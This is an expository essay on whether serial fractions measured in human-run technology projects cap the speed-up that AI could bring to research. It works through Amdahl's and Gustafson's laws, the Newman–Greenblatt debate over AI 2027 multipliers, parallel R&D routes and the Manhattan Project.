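# Whether serial fractions measured in human technology projects transfer to AI-led development

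## What a serial fraction is and what it is used to argue

The serial fraction of a project is the share of its elapsed time that more or faster thinking would not shorten. The term comes from computing, where it means the share of a program that a machine cannot divide among several processors. It entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because several heads of AI companies expect their systems to speed up science and technology many times over. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* collects a few of these forecasts. In one, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Sceptics answer that much of the time in a technology project goes on growing cells, building plants and waiting for regulators, and that even thinking a thousand times faster would not shorten these steps.

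To estimate a serial fraction, one works out how much of a finished project's time went on thinking, then calculates how long the project would have lasted if the thinking had taken no time. Humans ran these projects, so even a correct estimate may not hold when AI systems run the project. Establishing whether it does is harder than doing the calculation.

### Amdahl's law

The calculation goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who opposed the trend toward building computers from many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. This work appeared to be sequential, so it could not be divided among extra processors. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed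 of a sequential one. His paper contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint note, but the formula now called Amdahl's law takes only a few lines to derive.

Let a job take time T. Some share f of that time goes on work that one can accelerate, and the acceleration is S, so that S = 10 means ten times faster. The accelerated part used to take fT and now takes fT/S. The remaining part takes (1 − f)T, as before. The new duration is therefore T × ((1 − f) + f/S). Speed-up means the old duration divided by the new one for the same result, and T cancels:

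speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows without limit, f/S approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), where 1 − f is the serial fraction. If the serial fraction is one half, speeding up the other half can make the job at most twice as fast.

A fixed serial share of 40 per cent would cap the gain at 2.5, well short of Amdahl's range of five to seven. He reached that range by allowing that a machine built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping, which would raise the cap to 5. Cutting it to a third would raise the cap to 7.5, but he thought that highly improbable. So even in the paper that the law comes from, Amdahl treated the share he measured on existing machines as a starting point and expected designers to reduce it somewhat.

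### A ten-year example

A hypothetical project takes 120 months: 48 of thinking, followed by 36 of experiments, then 24 of factory building, then 12 of seeking approval. The 72 months after the thinking give a serial fraction of 0.6, so the project's speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however fast the thinking becomes.

| Acceleration of thinking | Months of thinking | Months in all | Speed-up |
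|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48 | 120 | 1 |
| 2 times | 24 | 96 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 4.8 | 76.8 | 1.56 |
| 90 times | 0.5 | 72.5 | 1.65 |
| without limit | 0 | 72 | 1.67 |

The first doubling saves two years, and all later improvements together save at most two more. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy works through the same case, with 40 per cent of the work accelerated 90 times, and reports that the whole gets done about 65 per cent faster. This speed-up of 1.65 times shortens the project by about 40 per cent, and the two percentages are easy to confuse.

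A serial fraction describes a project together with the workforce that carried it out. In the table's row where thinking runs ten times faster, the stages other than thinking still take 72 months, but the whole project falls to 76.8 months, so the serial fraction rises from 0.6 to 0.94.

### The transfer argument

Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, sorts the obstacles in science and engineering into five kinds: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. AI mainly relieves the first two. In pure mathematics, these might account for 90 per cent of the obstacles, and he finds a tenfold acceleration plausible. In commercial aviation, he puts the share that AI can address at perhaps 30 per cent, because people must still build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, persuade regulators and replace whole fleets. That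 limits the overall speedup to 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times.

Blekhman applies the same reasoning to biomedical research, with a higher serial fraction. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5 per cent of the total. A grant still takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and a mouse colony still takes many months to breed.

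Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The stage lengths on record for past projects are correct.
2. Thinking is the only stage that AI shortens.
3. An AI-led project has the same stages, in the same order, with the same goal.
4. Therefore the ceiling computed from past projects also applies to AI-led ones.

Given the premises, the conclusion follows by algebra, so any quarrel has to be with a premise.

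Duraisamy's 30 per cent and Blekhman's 5 per cent are illustrative stage lengths, and neither author claims to have timed anything. Errors in these figures matter little when the accelerated share is small. If the true figure for aviation were 35 per cent instead of 30, the cap would rise from 1.43 to 1.54, which is too small a change to affect anyone's plans. The cap is much more sensitive when the share is large. An accelerated share of 90 per cent gives a cap of 10, 99 per cent gives 100, and 99.9 per cent gives 1,000. For a field that consists almost entirely of thought, the cap depends on the tiny share of time spent on everything else, which would be very hard to measure.

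The claim that AI shortens only the thinking is not strict, since Duraisamy himself allows that AI can help with some parts of experiments and verification. It is also unclear whether a stage labelled "experiments" was long because nature is slow or because the people in charge could not give enough thought to planning it. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. He credits the speed to an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby, and he counts the case as evidence against AI because people and money did the work. The case also shows that the waiting times of ordinary laboratories can be shortened, so a ceiling computed from them would have been wrong for Capable, whether or not AI deserves the credit.

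The remaining assumption is that the stages, their order and the goal stay the same. Duraisamy acknowledges that his calculation assumes the bottlenecks keep their proportions, and that these could change once intelligence crosses some threshold. Gustafson's law describes a similar case in computing, where a larger machine takes on a larger job. The amount of work done in a fixed time then keeps growing if the serial part does not grow with the job. Duraisamy still considers the fixed version a reasonable starting model. It probably is, particularly for aviation, where few of the large items on his list seem to be cognitive work.

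### Three meanings of "serial"

Part of the trouble is that writers use one word for three properties of a piece of work.

Work is serial in Amdahl's sense when it cannot be divided among more minds. If each lemma in a proof depends on the last, ten mathematicians will not finish the proof in a tenth of the time, though one mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will.

In the transfer argument, work is serial when faster minds cannot shorten it. A cell culture that takes three weeks to grow is serial in this sense, but a laboratory with enough incubators can grow a hundred cultures at once, so such work may still be divisible. Some work can be neither divided nor shortened by faster minds, while other work has only one of these limits.

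The word is also used for work on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets a project's duration. In the example project, every stage is on this path because the stages run one after another. Real projects also have steps that run in parallel. Suppose the experiments in the example need an instrument that takes 20 months to arrive, and the team orders it on the first day. While thinking takes 48 months, the wait does not delay the project or appear in a record of stage lengths. If AI cuts the thinking to 4.8 months, the experiments still cannot begin until month 20. The project then takes 92 months, a speed-up of 1.30 rather than the 1.56 in the table. The old record overstates how useful AI would be in this case, so a failure of the transfer argument does not necessarily support optimists about AI.

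*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people working with AI agents. It applies Amdahl's law but reverses the roles in Duraisamy and Blekhman's account, where AI accelerates thinking and the physical world is the serial part. In Liang's model, the serial part is the human judgement needed for decisions that the agent cannot guess from what it already knows. The agents correspond to processors, and adding more of them does not help while a person has to settle each new question. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cuts the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36 when 30 per cent of decisions are novel, but doubling the size of the task still roughly doubles the human effort. The simulations run on the model's own assumptions, so they illustrate the claim but do not test it.

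Liang treats laboratory work, clinical trials and regulatory approval as a further limit, in addition to the bottleneck of human judgement. An agent that formed its own goals and needed no human specification would remove the judgement bottleneck, but it would not shorten clinical trials. Liang places such an agent outside the model.

### More minds and faster minds

AI could provide more minds, because a company can run many copies of a system, and it could also provide faster ones. Suppose that, of the 48 months of thinking in the example, 12 consist of a chain of insights in which each depends on the one before, while the other 36 can be divided freely. The example assumes that the remaining 72 months of the project stay the same. An unlimited number of minds working at human speed would eliminate the 36 months but not the 12, so the project would take 84 months, a speed-up of 1.43. If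 the original team instead thought 30 times faster, it would finish all its thinking in 1.6 months and the project in 73.6, a speed-up of 1.63. Both changes together would give a speed-up of 1.66.

Extra minds can also help where extra speed does not. A fast thinker still has to wait while an experiment runs, but a large group can watch every experiment in progress, check the next designs for flaws, and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) list such uses in *Takeoff Forecast* and try to estimate the effects of speed and numbers separately. Their forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates steeply. They imagine an AI company in which every researcher works 30 times faster, and estimate that progress in software would go about 7 times faster. The gain is smaller than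 30 because people who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland reckon that this would cut their progress per hour of thought to about 22 per cent of its normal rate, and 30 times 0.22 is roughly 7. Having 30 times as many researchers as well would speed up progress by a further factor of only about 3. The 22 per cent rests on two informal polls, one of them with six respondents, which the forecasters adjusted by judgement, so these figures are guesses, though they are about the right quantities.

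Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, also estimate that adding researchers helps relatively little. Under their assumptions, going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 multiplies effective labour by about 3. They expect more from speed, and argue for this by considering a slower company. It has a week where a normal company has a year, with the same total computing, a fifth of the staff and nobody above the median in skill. They expect it to achieve at most what the normal company does in about a tenth of its year. If slowing researchers down hurts that much, they argue, then making them 50 times faster, 50 times more numerous and all world-class should help at least as much. Their best guess is a factor of 20. They doubt most of the reasons they consider for why this symmetry might fail, but say that experiments could settle questions that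 are beyond the reach of general comparisons.

Throughput is how many results arrive per unit of time, and latency is how long one result takes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a company poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed a factor of about 4 in their own output. Both figures measure throughput. Neither measures how long a new model takes from first idea to release, which is what a serial fraction would limit.

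### The exchange over AI 2027

An argument between Steve Newman, a software engineer, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shows what happens when the meanings are not kept apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland had set out a ladder of AI systems with a multiplier on the pace of AI research for each rung: 5 for a "superhuman coder", 25 for a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 for full superintelligence. They estimated that humans alone would need about 4 years, 19 years and 95 years to climb from each rung to the next. The multipliers squeezed this into roughly one year. (They published a revised model at the end of 2025; the dispute concerns the original.)

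Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that such multipliers require nearly every activity in AI research to speed up. There are many such activities, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some will be hard to speed up. Newman quotes the forecasters' answer that even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and AI did not speed it up, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas real research has many different parts, and a gain in one will not always make up for a lack in another.

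Newman made the argument most sharply in reply to a commenter who suggested that Amdahl's law might work the other way, since AI could be strong exactly where humans are the bottleneck. Newman's example has 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 per cent of the workload. AI is vastly better than humans at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little or no better at the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so progress can accelerate at most 100-fold.

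Greenblatt thought this roughly right, except that it left out the AI's speed. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and there are 30 times as many of them. Even if the systems are no better than humans at the 10 stubborn activities and extra copies don't help, they still finish those activities 30 times faster. The 1 per cent shrinks to a thirtieth of 1 per cent, and the cap on the overall speed-up rises from 100 to 3,000.

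Greenblatt's correction is sound for work that consists of thinking. Newman counted the activities as serial because AI minds are no better at them and adding more minds does not help, but did not account for speed. However, 3,000 is a ceiling, reached only if the other 99 per cent takes no time at all. If that part gained the full factor of 900 from 30 times the speed and 30 times as many minds, the total speedup would be about 700. The correction also fails for anything other than thinking. If the remaining 1 per cent is time spent waiting for a training run on a fixed stock of chips, faster researchers wait just as long and the cap stays at 100. Newman's figure is also imprecise, because 1 per cent of the workload is 1 per cent of the elapsed time only if all the activities happen one after another. If some overlap, the serial activities could add no time or a good deal more than 1 per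 cent, depending on whether they are on the critical path.

Newman answered that speed does not help where competence is missing. Many very fast systems that choose experiments badly cannot match one that chooses them well. This limit is real, but it applies to AI systems at a given date and goes away as they improve. Greenblatt pointed out that the forecast's definitions already exclude systems with this limit, because a superhuman AI researcher must choose experiments at least as well as the best human. If Newman thought such gaps would persist, he disagreed with the estimate of how long it takes to reach that milestone.

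Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had depended mainly on misreading the milestones, and he no longer expected the law to limit progress once each milestone had arrived. He thought he might instead lengthen his estimate of the time needed to reach them. He still doubted the very large multipliers, though he allowed that his intuition could be wrong. He wanted a full list of what goes into making a new model, which he had not found anywhere, and he was unsure that such speed-ups were possible while the supplies of computing power, human-made data and human experts stayed roughly constant.

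Greenblatt's correction does not resolve the doubt about computing. At the largest multiplier, 2,000 times the normal pace, a year of progress takes less than four and a half hours. If each year of progress needs at least one irreplaceable training run that lasts a day, the multiplier cannot exceed 365. Greenblatt agreed that computing was the important question, but he thought AI systems could work around much of the shortage. Better judgement about which experiments to run, combined with flawless execution, might make a fixed amount of computing more than 100 times as useful. He based this on a guess that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much out of the same computing as the median one, and he extended that gap beyond the human range. He called the extrapolation naive, but defended it because he saw no sign of the gains slowing down among humans.

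## Doing a larger job instead of the same job faster

Amdahl's law describes a fixed job. In 1988 John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out that people who get a bigger computer usually run a bigger job on it. On bigger jobs, his team had reached speed-ups that Amdahl's formula seemed to rule out. Technology developers might do the same. If thought becomes abundant, they may attempt more in ten years instead of finishing the old project early, and the speed-up limit calculated for the old project would then be of little use to them.

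### The Sandia results

In the 1980s many people believed that several per cent of the work in real scientific programs was serial, which would limit the speed-up to a few dozen times however many processors a machine had. After a conference in November 1985, Alan Karp challenged the field to show a speed-up of at least 200 times on a real application. Gustafson and two colleagues did so in March 1988.

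*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports that a machine with 1,024 processors ran a simulation of stress in a beam 1,021 times as fast as a single processor, one of surface waves 1,020 times as fast, and one of an unstable fluid 1,016 times as fast. Gustafson put the serial share of these programs at 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. For 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 201 if the serial share is 0.4 per cent and 111 if it is 0.8 per cent.

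The programs divide a region of space into grid points, and the team gave each processor its own patch, so a machine with more processors worked on a finer or larger grid. In the wave simulation, each processor handled 192 by 192 points and the whole machine 6,144 by 6,144. That grid needs 340 megabytes of memory, and one processor had half a megabyte, so nobody could run the job on a single processor for comparison. Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) explain in *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* how they calculated the comparison instead. If a run takes 10,000 seconds, and the average processor spends 40 of them on work that a single processor would not have to do, the machine is 99.6 per cent efficient. Its 1,024 processors are then about 1,020 times as fast as one processor, which would have taken almost four months to do the same job.

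The formula behind these figures, which Gustafson credits to his Sandia colleague Edwin Barsis, starts from the large machine. Let s be the serial share of the running time on N processors, and call that running time 1. A single processor would need the same time s for the serial part, but N times as long for the rest. So

scaled speed-up = s + (1 − s)N

The team also ran jobs of a fixed size on one processor and on all 1,024, and the speed-up was 502 to 637, already well above Karp's target. The programmers had cut the time that processors spent exchanging messages and waiting for one another, which reduced the serial share to between 0.06 and 0.1 per cent. The sceptics had therefore been wrong about the serial share even for jobs of a fixed size. Enlarging the jobs then raised the speed-up from around 600 to more than 1,000.

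### One law, measured on two runs

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) showed that the two formulas are the same law. Amdahl's serial share is a fraction of the time the job takes on one processor, while Gustafson's is a fraction of the time it takes on many. Gustafson's share is larger for the same job because adding processors shortens only the parallel work.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on 100 processors, and 60 of those hours are serial, so that s = 0.6. A single processor would need the same 60 hours plus 100 times the other 40, which makes 4,060 hours. The scaled speed-up is 40.6. On the single-processor run, the serial share is 60/4,060, or 0.0148, and Amdahl's formula gives 1/(0.0148 + 0.9852/100), which is also 40.6. In general, one converts Gustafson's share into Amdahl's like this:

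Amdahl's share = s / (s + (1 − s)N)

Sandia's serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent then become 0.0004 to 0.0008 per cent, and with these values Amdahl's formula reproduces the speed-ups of 1,020 and 1,016. Shi argues that Gustafson believed he had found an exception to the law because he put a fraction measured on 1,024 processors into a formula that needs the fraction measured on one. Shi recommends using times instead of percentages.

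He is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't refute Gustafson's claim about how people use computers. Lu (2026) explains in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* that Amdahl holds the division between serial and parallel work fixed as the machine grows, while Gustafson lets it change. If users run a larger job on every larger machine, the serial share keeps falling and the cap on speedup keeps rising.

The example project's serial fraction of 0.6 comes from a run without acceleration, so it belongs in Amdahl's formula, which gives a speedup of 1.66 when thinking runs 100 times faster. Putting 0.6 into Gustafson's formula gives 40.6, but this assumes that an AI-led project would also spend 60 per cent of its time on experiments, building and approval. That would happen if developers did a hundred times as much thinking in the usual 48 months. Records of past projects cannot establish whether they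 will, because that depends on what developers decide to attempt.

### More results or earlier ones

If they do, the project contains 4,800 months, or 400 years, of thinking at the old pace, plus the usual 72 months of everything else. The original team would have needed 406 years to finish it. The AI-led team still finishes in month 120, so the factor of 40.6 reflects a larger amount of work and no time saved.

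In the last section's terms, throughput has risen and latency has not changed. insideHPC's *Balancing Amdahl’s Law vs. Gustafson-Barsis’ Law* (2013) describes the work of three Intel engineers who treat the two as separate gains from parallel computing that a programmer has to balance. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes that some users have problems that do not grow. These users only want to finish sooner, while others want to run problems that are too large for the machines they have. Gustafson and colleagues had the second group in mind, for whom the fixed quantity is how long they are willing to wait for an answer. Someone who needs a treatment for a particular disease belongs to the first group, and is better served by that one treatment in six years than by treatments for forty diseases in ten.

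The figure of 40.6 also depends on the assumption that every month of thought is equally useful. At Sandia, engineers used the extra processors to compute on a finer grid, and they knew how useful that was to them. Lu distinguishes stages in which more computing keeps improving the result from stages in which it mostly raises throughput. Extra computing adds little to the classical method of drawing a three-dimensional scene once the resolution is fixed, while methods that trace rays of light keep improving the picture as they take more samples. A 400-year design study might well resemble the classical method, because designers who have thought for long enough need a measurement more than another idea.

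### Whether the other stages stay the same size

Gustafson's law holds only if the serial part does not grow with the job, which Gustafson offered only as a first approximation. Loading the program, starting it up and moving data in and out took about as long for a large grid as for a small one. According to the companion paper, however, a user can ask a simulation for an almost unlimited amount of output, and past some point the output slows the run. Gustafson and colleagues asked for just enough to follow a computation as it progressed, which took less than two seconds on any job. The serial part at Sandia therefore stayed small partly because the researchers limited the output they asked for.

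A larger technology project usually needs more experiments and more factories. AI-led development also differs from the Sandia case because AI adds thinking capacity without adding laboratories, whereas each additional processor at Sandia came with its own memory, so the whole machine grew together.

Scope here means the amount of thinking in the example project, with the original amount set at 1. The table gives the largest scope that still fits into 120 months if thinking runs 100 times faster and each doubling of the scope lengthens the other 72 months by some percentage.

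| Lengthening of the other stages per doubling of scope | Largest scope that fits into ten years |
|---|---|
| none | 100 |
| 10 per cent | 21 |
| 25 per cent | 4.6 |
| 100 per cent | 1.7 |

The top row is Gustafson's case. In the bottom row, the other stages grow in proportion to the thinking, and the developer gains no more than Amdahl's formula allows. If the other stages lengthen by only a tenth per doubling, the developer loses almost four fifths of the gain. A real project could fall in any of these rows, depending on how much of the extra physical work can be done in parallel. A developer who has to queue for a single test rig is close to the bottom row.

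### Several routes at once

A larger job does produce the result sooner when nobody knows which technical method will work and the developer tries several at once, stopping when the first one succeeds.

Suppose each route takes 2 years for certain, plus a random delay that averages 8. Let the delay follow an exponential distribution, which means that a route that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding next month however long it has already been running. The probability that the delay lasts longer than t years is then e^(−t/8). With n independent routes, the probability that all of them are delayed for longer than t is this number multiplied by itself n times, or e^(−nt/8). That is again an exponential distribution, with an average of 8/n. So

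average time to the first success = 2 + 8/n years

The work takes 10 years on average with one route, 6 with two, 3.6 with five and 2.8 with ten. It never takes less than 2 years, however many routes there are.

Dividing 10 by this expression gives a speed-up of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/n), which is Amdahl's formula with a serial fraction of 0.2. A historian with the record of a single-route project that spent all ten years on experiments would put the serial fraction at 1, because faster thinking would not have shortened any of those experiments. But eight of the ten years were due to bad luck with that one route, and starting more routes would have removed most of them.

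Assuming an exponential distribution favors this strategy, because early successes are then fairly common and one of ten routes is likely to succeed early. If the delay could instead be anything from 4 to 12 years with equal probability, it would still average 8 years, but the first of ten routes would succeed only after 4.7 years on average. The record may also come from a field where many teams were already competing, so that the recorded date is the first success of several. With the same 4-to-12-year range, the first of five teams would succeed after 5.3 years on average, and raising the number to fifty would save less than a year and a half.

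In the example project, suppose the 36 months of experiments consisted of 6 months that any route needs and an exponentially distributed delay averaging 30 months. Trying ten independent routes in parallel would cut the experiments to 9 months on average. If thinking also ran ten times faster on every route, the project would take 4.8 + 9 + 24 + 12 = 49.8 months, a speed-up of 2.41, which is above the ceiling of 1.67 computed from the record. Exceeding the ceiling this way requires ten laboratories as well as ten groups of thinkers, and AI can supply only the thinkers.

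### What parallel routes cost

Economists studied this trade-off in the early Cold War, when the US Air Force was paying for several designs of the same weapon. Richard Nelson, formerly of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, gave a numerical example in a 1961 article. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through it. A prototype of a new fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design is good and needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it is poor and needs 50 months and $100 million.

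With one prototype, the average is 58 months and $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.36, and the averages fall to 50.8 months and $88 million. Further prototypes save time but raise the cost. With five, the averages are about 42 months and $104 million. Since even a good design needs 40 months, the largest possible speed-up over one prototype in this example is 1.45. Nelson supposed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

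Scherer objects that Nelson did not consider trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds one prototype at a time, moves on only if it is poor, and stops after at most three, the average cost falls to $80.4 million, but the average time rises to 65.7 months. Small university laboratories tend to work in this cheaper, slower way. Trying designs in parallel makes sense when delay is expensive.

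*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier memo by Nelson (1959), says the case for parallel routes is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI could make the early steps of a route cheaper wherever they consist of design work. But *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition*, a later RAND study of military procurement, warns that parallel development isn't always appropriate and says planners should accurately assess how mature the key subsystems are. Maturity is hard to assess in the same cases where several routes would help most.

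### The Manhattan Project

The best-known use of parallel routes is the Manhattan Project, which in early 1942 had several untried ways of producing fissile material. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Difficult Choices*, a review that May found no front runner among three methods of enriching uranium and one of making plutonium, and recommended moving all four towards production planning as fast as possible. Scherer counts five routes at that stage, each expected to cost about $100 million, and says the project carried four of them through to production.

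The leaders could easily have picked the wrong one. As Scherer notes, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, and one of the two favourites of December 1941 proved intractable, so the project cancelled the production plant for it in November 1942. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the project's executive committee considered relying entirely on a different method that same month, but decided against it. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from two of the methods combined, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. A calculation that stops at the first success misses the benefit when two methods turn out to work better together than either would alone.

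Nobody knows how much time the parallel routes saved, because nobody knows how long any one of them would have taken with the whole budget. The project is also a famous success, and Scherer concedes there is no systematic evidence on how common such strategies are. But the case does show that uncertainty about the route can put years at risk, and that competent people with every reason to choose well had to build to resolve it, because they could not do so by thinking. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three enrichment technologies running in parallel at one vast industrial site in Tennessee, while plutonium production had its own complex at Hanford in Washington state. A country at war was willing to pay for all of them. Where each route needs its own plant, abundant thought would add candidate routes but not the money to build the plants.

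Many projects can try many options while trials are cheap, then narrow the field before trials become expensive. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 related compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took five into further experiments. AI is more likely to help with that kind of search than with choosing among five $100 million plants.

### Routes that fail together

The calculation with ten routes assumed the routes were independent. Scherer points out that an organisation running many trials may favour the same broad approach in all of them, which lowers the average return. Some duplication happens even without a favoured approach. Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at random at a board with 100 different prizes, and after 100 throws, about 36 had landed on prizes already taken.

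AI systems might do worse because a thousand copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to rank the possible routes similarly and overlook the same things. A manager can get around the similar rankings by assigning each copy a different route, but this does not help if all the copies share a mistaken belief about, say, how a material behaves. Human teams are not independent either. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many of the possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge, so rival teams choose from much the same list. The relevant comparison is with the human teams that would otherwise have done the work, and it requires measuring how often AI systems make the same mistakes as one another.

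The gain is much smaller if the routes share even some of their delay. Suppose 4 of the 8 years of average delay come from a cause that holds up every route equally, and the other 4 vary independently. One route still takes 10 years on average, but ten now take 2 + 4 + 0.4 = 6.4 years instead of 2.8, and adding more routes can't bring the average below 6. If half the delay in the example project's experiments has a common cause, the project's speed-up with ten routes falls from 2.41 to 1.90, which is still above the ceiling of 1.67.

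### Whether more agents help with novel work

Liang, whose model of people directing AI agents appeared in the last section, accepts Gustafson's law only for routine work. Agents let people take on more routine problems in the same time, which Liang calls exploitation scaling. Liang argues that exploration does not scale this way because each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before.

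Part of the argument concerns organisations. Liang models a task of 5,000 decisions shared among a team. Without AI, the best team has 100 members and finishes in 100 units of time. When each person has agents that multiply their output by ten, the best team has 18 members and finishes in about 55 units. The gain is less than twofold because each person's larger output makes more work for colleagues who have to fit the pieces together. Liang assumed the values for coordination overhead, so the size of the effect is only illustrative.

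Liang also applies the limit to AI systems that do research themselves. He argues that faster systems would reach insights sooner, but that running more copies would not help. He cites the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's remark that if numbers helped, AI companies would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems. This is weak evidence, since good researchers are scarce and expensive, and copies of an AI system might be neither. Liang's estimate for biology is also less exact than he suggests. He supposes that 10 per cent of scientific labour is serial insight, which caps the speed-up at a factor of 10, and says that this yields Amodei's forecast of a century's progress in 5 to 10 years. With that cap, a century's progress would take at least 10 years, and doing it in 5 would require a serial share of no more than 5 per cent.

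Liang assumes in his model that an agent learns nothing during a task. An agent that did learn might need less and less guidance as it went along, and human effort would then grow much more slowly than the task. He considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail, but holds that no current system learns during a task.

The claim that insights come one after another is plausible within a single route, but much less so when nobody knows which route is right. Each method the Manhattan Project pursued was new, and the groups working on them did not have to wait for one another's discoveries. More people helped with this novel work by following several chains of insight at the same time. Liang's limit would hold across routes only if they all depended on the same missing idea. That does happen, and in the calculation with ten routes it would be one source of the four years that adding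 routes cannot remove.

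## Whether past stage lengths reflect a shortage of human thought

The ceiling of 1.67 for the example project assumes that faster thinking would not have shortened any of its experiments. A record of stage lengths cannot confirm this. People name a stage after its main activity, so a stage called "experiments" may include weeks when the equipment stood idle while somebody worked out what the last result meant. It may also include trials that the team ran only because they were cheaper than having an expert think the problem through. In either case, the stage was long partly because expert time was scarce, and it could shrink if AI made expert thinking abundant. The ceiling could therefore be too low even for a project that keeps the same goal, route and order of stages.

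### Thinking hidden inside experiments

Suppose the 36 months of experiments in the example consisted of 12 rounds. In each round, the apparatus ran for one month, and the team then spent two months analysing the result and scheduling the next run. The apparatus then accounts for 12 of the 36 months, and the other 24 were thinking time counted as experiment time. Adding the 24 months of building and 12 of approval to the 12 apparatus months gives 48 months that faster thinking cannot shorten, so the ceiling on the speedup rises from 1.67 to 120/48, or 2.5. If thinking runs ten times faster, the project takes 55.2 months instead of the 76.8 calculated earlier.

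Some of the rounds may also have been avoidable. If better planning had produced the same results in six rounds instead of twelve, the apparatus would have run for only 6 months and the ceiling would be 2.86. Eliminating the experiments would raise it only to 3.33, because building and approval would still take 36 months.

The result depends on what happened in the two months between runs. If the team spent one of them waiting for a shared machine, the experiments hid only 12 months of thinking and the ceiling is 2. Time recorded as thinking can also include waiting. If 12 of the 48 months recorded as thinking were spent waiting for a supplier's samples, and the experiments contained no hidden thinking, the ceiling falls to 1.43. A list of stage lengths is not enough to settle such questions for a particular project, but a log of when the equipment was running would be.

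Some evidence comes from AI research, where an experiment usually means training a model and measuring what it can do, which requires computing power rather than a laboratory. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined a company that replaced every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its supply of computing power grew at the usual rate. They said that coding time usually limits small experiments, which suggests that these include a good deal of thinking time. Large experiments include less because teams remove most bugs at small scale first. One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so extra thought would not help enormously.

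The interviewees also estimated how much faster the experimental parts of a project would go if particular human failings disappeared. For experiments without bugs, the answers ran from 5 per cent faster to 5 times faster, and for better-designed experiments from 10 per cent to 5 times. Part of the spread comes from what people count as a bug. One researcher included experiments that answer a question people recognise as misguided only when they see the results, and thought that avoiding these would bring a significant gain. On design, another said that many people already choose experiments very well and that noise in the data limits how well anyone can choose. All these figures are guesses by people who knew the work, but they concern the quantity that the scarcity argument depends on.

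### Durations as choices

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued against predicting the effects of a new policy from relationships measured under an old one, because people had adapted their behaviour to the old policy and would adapt again to the new one. The usual example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment may have been lower in years of high inflation, but if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and the link breaks down.

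The number of tests recorded in past technology projects reflects a shortage of expert thought. A manager who has few experts and plenty of test equipment will tell the team to try things and see. If expert thought becomes abundant, the same manager will have every test planned, simulated and criticised first. A cell culture needs a month to grow however many experts are available, so that month is safer to carry over to an AI-led project than the length of the whole stage.

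Lucas's argument is a reason to expect change, but it does not establish the direction. Abundant thought could lengthen the experimental stage, because a team with more good ideas has more to test.

A project's duration also depends on how much the buyer will pay to finish sooner. In Nelson's fighter example from the last section, the Air Force does best to build three prototypes, and development takes 46.5 months on average. If it valued each month saved at $5 million instead of $1 million, it should build five, and the average for the same fighter would fall to 42.3 months. The difference is modest, and Nelson made up the numbers to illustrate a principle. His example also concerns spending on prototypes, whereas AI would supply thought.

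Researchers also choose how long to spend on a project. *The unintended consequences of large language models* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a scientist looks for promising projects, picks some to develop, and works on each until another hour on it is worth less than an hour spent elsewhere. If AI shortens the search for projects, the scientist can start something new sooner, so every hour becomes more valuable. The scientist then takes up a smaller fraction of the projects found and develops each less thoroughly, so development gets shorter even though AI has not sped it up.

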